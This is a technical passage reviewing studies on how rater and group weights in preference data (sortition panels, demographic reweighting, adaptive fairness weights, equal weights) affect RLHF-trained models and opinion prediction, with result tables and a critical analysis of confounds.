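Many datasets don't record who the raters were. If they record which comparisons came from the same person, a developer can sort raters by their choices. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in *MaxMin-RLHF* with an expectation-maximization algorithm. In outline, the developer starts with a rough division of the raters, fits a reward model to each cluster, moves each rater to the cluster whose model best predicts that rater's choices, and repeats those last two steps.

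The method needs several comparisons per person on which the groups differ, since choices on which they agree don't help identify a rater's group. In the running example, members of A prefer X to Y 73% of the time and members of B 27%. If the two groups are equally common, a guess at a rater's group from one such choice is wrong 27% of the time. With 5 choices on pairs that divide the groups equally strongly, the error falls to 12%, and with 15 it falls to 3%.

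The census also has no figures for clusters. If the raters are representative, the developer can use a cluster's share of the raters to estimate its share of the population. If the raters aren't representative but their ages and regions are known, the developer can first rake their weights to match the population on age and region, then add up the weights in each cluster to estimate its share.

Without a record of who made which comparison, even unlimited data may not reveal the shares, as in the earlier example with three tied answers. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations in which the answers are not tied. In both, everyone ranks three answers, P, Q and S, and always chooses the one they rank higher.

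| Ranking, best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, S | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Q, P, S | 1/3 | 0 |
| S, P, Q | 1/3 | 0 |
| S, Q, P | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer P to S, and two thirds prefer Q to S. But Q is the favorite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. A developer who wanted to weight people by their favorite answer could not tell from these comparisons which weights to use.

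An answer's share still can't exceed its lowest win rate, so Q's share could be anything from zero to one third. With more answers, this limit can be well above the actual share. In Kim and colleagues' data on 20 films, the average limit was 19%, while the average film was the favorite of 5% of people.

Giving each rater an anonymous number would let a developer tell the two populations apart. In the first, everyone who prefers Q to P also prefers Q to S, while in the second, everyone who prefers Q to P prefers S to Q, so two linked judgments per person are enough here. These judgments would not reveal anyone's age or country, so a developer who wants population weights for demographic groups would still have to ask raters for that information.

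## Experiments that changed the weights

Very few experiments compare language models trained under different weights. The most direct is in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by Sana, Wu and Wells. They trained models on ratings from people chosen to resemble the American public, then checked how well the models followed principles that Americans had written.

### Training on a panel drawn by lot

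Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. Sana and colleagues applied it to PRISM, after turning its scores into 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 raters. They looked for panels that matched US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category with 20% of the population had to make up 18% to 22% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

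Many different panels meet the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets up a lottery among them that makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the "hard panel" scheme, the researchers drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. In the "soft panel" scheme, they trained on everyone's comparisons and gave rater i a weight of π_i, that rater's chance of selection in the lottery. Both schemes also used the per-rater correction described earlier, so raters gained no extra influence by rating more answers.

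For comparison, they trained on all of PRISM without weights and on PRISM's own US census sample. They used DPO on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and ran each one for 3,538 steps. That is two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the panel's comparisons.

The test used a constitution of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers presented in a different order each time. Each score below is the average number of rival models, out of four, that a model's answer beat.

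| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Score, 1B model | Score, 3B model | Score, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US census sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

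In direct comparisons between the 8B models, weighting all raters beat unweighted training in 52.0% of votes (95% confidence interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). Training on the panel beat unweighted training in 61.8% of votes and the census sample in 57.6%.

### Why the panel did better than the weights

The panel's larger gain can't come from the weights alone, because on average the two schemes use the same weights. Let L_i be the average loss on rater i's comparisons. The panel's loss is the sum of L_i over its members, divided by 145. Rater i is a member with probability π_i, so the expected loss over the whole lottery is

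(1/145) Σ π_i L_i

This is exactly the loss in the weighted scheme. Yet with the 8B model, the panel scored 0.53 points higher than unweighted training, while the weighted scheme scored only 0.08 points higher.

Sana and colleagues suggest that the panel beat the census sample because the lottery protects rare combinations of characteristics and treats demographically identical raters alike. But the weighted scheme uses the same lottery, so it should share these advantages.

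Dataset size may be a better explanation. At every model size, the smallest dataset ranked first, the next smallest second and the full dataset last. Training many times on a few comparisons can change a model more than training twice on many, and the panel run moved the 8B model's parameters about 15% further than the unweighted run. The researchers therefore retrained on the two small datasets for fewer steps, to make the parameters move about equally far in every run. The order stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the weighted scheme shrank only from 0.45 to 0.43. So the size of the update does not explain the result, but repetition still might, because the shortened panel run used each comparison about 12 times.

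The panel's result may also be due to chance in who was selected. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions and rankings, so they do not measure how much the result would vary with another panel. A model trained on 145 raters picked at random, without quotas, would help separate the effect of representativeness from that of dataset size, but none of the five models was trained this way.

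The 52.0% also doesn't isolate the effect of demographic weights, because the weighted scheme gave prolific raters less influence per comparison, while unweighted training counted every comparison once. A run that gave all 1,394 raters equal weight would separate the two changes. The two-point lead is also small compared with the judge's tendency to pick the longer answer, which won 53.7% of all comparisons. Length was only weakly related to rank, so it can't explain the whole ranking, but it could explain part of such a narrow lead.

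Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The quotas did not cover country, so a British Catholic could fill an American Catholic's place. This mostly foreign panel still matched American principles better than the US census sample did. Perhaps the quotas on religion, education and marital status, which the census sample lacked, matter more than nationality, or the advantage might have nothing to do with representation. People voted on the constitution's rules, so it probably contains mainly principles with broad support, on which different weights would make little difference.

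### Correcting an unbalanced pool

Simulated raters allow a cleaner test, because the researcher knows what the population wants. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict whether people would find a tweet offensive. They imagined a population that was half tolerant people and half sensitive people. They started from real labels for 3,000 tweets, then lowered the chance of an "offensive" label by 5 to 30 percentage points for tolerant raters and raised it by the same amount for sensitive raters.

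A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from tolerant raters and six from sensitive raters. An unbalanced dataset had six from tolerant raters and three from sensitive raters. To correct the imbalance, the researchers duplicated the sensitive raters' labels, which doubled their weight without adding any information.

The correction worked for the model's probabilities. With the unbalanced data, the gap between the predicted probability and the share of annotators who called a tweet offensive grew as the two types disagreed more, but correcting the data kept it close to the gap for representative data. The F1 score, which measures how well the model's yes-or-no verdicts match the labels, was about the same for every dataset.

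If the two types differ from the average by 30 points in opposite directions, having twice as many labels from the tolerant type lowers the share of "offensive" labels by 10 points. A tweet that 70% of the population finds offensive would then get that label 60% of the time, so the estimated probability would be wrong but the majority label would stay the same. The majority label would change only for tweets that between 50% and 60% of the population finds offensive. In a reward model, a drop from 70% to 60% in the share preferring the better answer would shrink its reward advantage over the other answer from 0.85 to 0.41. The better answer would still rank first, but the policy would favor it less. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss this effect of the weights.

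The correction appeared to help on tweets that divided annotators roughly evenly, but it did not clearly help with hate speech, which made up only about 17% of the labels.

### Raising the weight of badly served groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, returned to their adaptive method, which gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. The method switches to a plain average when a fairness index reaches a threshold, which they raised from 0.9 to 0.99 to keep the adaptive weights active for most of training. They then trained three small models to predict the opinions of countries and of American demographic groups.

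The adaptive method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with weighting all groups equally. In most settings, it also gave a higher overall score than training only for the worst-served group.

The comparison changes more than the weights, however. When the adaptive formula is active, the reward is

log( (1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g) )

where N is the number of groups and the weights α_g sum to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, this is close to (1/N) Σ α_g r_g, which is a weighted average divided by the number of groups. If ten groups all give an answer a reward of 0.5, the plain average is 0.5 but the adaptive formula gives about 0.05. Shrinking the reward tenfold has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty ten times as heavy. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, the experiment therefore compares different penalties as well as different weights.

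### Predicting national opinion

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu and colleagues compared population weights with equal weights. They used existing language models to predict how people in a country would answer a survey question, and did not train a model on preferences. For each question, a model chose relevant characteristics, such as religion or education, and a program listed their combinations with age and gender. Removing implausible combinations left about 32 groups per question and country. A model then generated a description of a typical member of each group, wrote a few views that person might hold, and predicted an answer distribution for each view. The researchers averaged the distributions within each group and then combined the groups.

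They tested this on 28,763 question-country pairs. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and actual national answers, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.83. The last column is for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on different communities' texts.

| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Modular Pluralism |
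|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.3292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.3366 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.3551 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.3369 |

Equal weights reduced the distance by 0.5% to 2.9%. The choice of weights mattered much less than the method as a whole, which beat Modular Pluralism by 13% to 25%. Wu and colleagues also tried "inverse" weights, proportional to one minus each group's population share, which gave almost the same results as equal weights. The two rules barely differ with 32 groups. A group with 20% of the population gets 2.6% of the weight under the inverse rule and 3.1% under equal weights.

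National opinion is a population-weighted average, so population weights would give exactly the right answer if the predictions were perfect and the population shares were correct. Equal weights did better, which can happen only if some errors cancel. Suppose 80% of a country belongs to a group in which 60% support a policy, and the rest to a group in which 20% do. National support is 52%. If the model correctly predicts 20% for the small group but overestimates the large group at 80%, population weights give 68% and equal weights give 50%. Equal weights come closer because they give less influence to the overestimate.

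Wu and colleagues explain their result in the same way. In the poorest countries, the third of groups with the largest weights had an error 13.8% higher than the third with the smallest. In the richest countries the difference was only 1.8%, and the correlations between weight and error were weak throughout. They also measured a group's error against national opinion instead of its own, so a group whose views differ from the country's would appear to have a large error.

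The population weights were rough, which is another possible explanation. The researchers had national totals for each characteristic and multiplied them as if the characteristics were unrelated. If 20% of adults are over 65 and 30% have degrees, this method puts graduates over 65 at 6% of adults, even in a country where few older people went to university.

Equal weights came slightly closer to national opinion, the target, because the estimates were faulty, and better estimates would remove that advantage. Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. A large group counts for more than a small one in national opinion, so someone who favors equal weights on moral grounds has to argue that national opinion is the wrong target, and predicting it more accurately can't support that argument.

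### How people fare under different rules

The experiments described so far measured agreement with principles, labels or survey answers, but Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much individuals would gain or lose. They inferred each person's preferences from that person's own choices in four datasets, then calculated everyone's welfare under several rules, including choosing the model with the highest average welfare, pooled training, and a lottery over each person's ideal model. A welfare of zero means a person does no better than with a model that chooses at random. All the rules count people equally, so the results show the effect of the rule, not of different group weights.

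Among 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, welfare varied widely under all three rules, and each rule left some people worse off than random choice would. The researchers then used their bounds on harm to set a minimum welfare for everyone. This prevented the harm but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of the drop.

In all four datasets, the lottery spread welfare most evenly when people chose consistently. The table compares how much the lottery lowered average welfare, reported earlier, with two other measures. The majority margin is higher when people are less divided, and the last column shows how well the fitted preferences predict choices left out of the fitting.

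| Dataset | Average majority margin | Average welfare lost by the lottery | Left-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

In the food data, people mostly agree about which features are good but disagree about how much each one matters. The lottery still loses 31% of the possible welfare, because people who value the same things in different proportions can disagree about a decision that trades one of those things for another.

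The Moral Machine figure is probably too high. The fitted preferences predict only 60% of the choices left out of the fitting, and guessing would get 50%, so the preferences contain a lot of noise. Noise makes people look more divided than they are, which would exaggerate the loss.

### When weights change the result

The effect of new weights on a pair of answers depends on how far the weights move and how much the groups disagree. Let q_g be the rate at which group g prefers the first answer. If the groups' weights change from s_g to w_g, the overall rate changes by

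Σ (w_g − s_g) · q_g

With two groups, the change in the overall rate is the amount of weight moved times the difference between the groups' rates. Suppose a developer moves 10 percentage points of weight from one group to the other. If the groups prefer the first answer 50% and 60% of the time, the overall rate changes by 1 point. If they prefer it 10% and 90% of the time, the overall rate changes by 8 points. The ranking changes only if the overall rate crosses 50%. Changing the ratio of two groups had such large effects in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation because the groups had opposite tastes.

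Reweighting can have almost no effect even when it changes many people's influence. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored an identical answer at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the cases into four types and calculated the average difference for each type, first giving every case equal weight and then giving every person equal weight. The average for each type moved by less than one point, and the average across all 44 cases fell from 35.0 to 33.2. This small descriptive comparison did not involve training a model, and it shows only that people with several cases were not very different from people with one.

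The same researchers found a much larger effect when raters' weights were related to their opinions. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, and measured how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, relative to that person's usual variation. People with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The measure also counts people as inconsistent if they distinguish between mild and severe requests on one theme, so this filter may remove real opinions along with the noise.

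Demographic and ideological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so matching the raters to the census would do little to correct this source of bias. Similarly, in the Korean polling simulation that Song and Hong cite, weighting reduced bias only to the extent that the weighting variables explained people's answers.

Evidence from ordinary classifiers also fits the formula. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines weights meant to make positive predictions about equally common across groups. The weights made no significant difference when the predicted event was equally common in each group. When it was not, they lowered the rate of positive predictions for groups with a higher starting rate, by 1.5 percentage points for a minority group and 0.4 for a majority group.

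A developer can estimate the effect of new weights before training a model. Using each group's choice rates on a sample of pairs, the developer can apply the formula to get the overall rate under each candidate set of weights, then count the pairs whose preferred answer changes, as it does for X and Y in the running example. If hardly any do, the new weights will mainly change how strongly the model favors answers it already ranks first.
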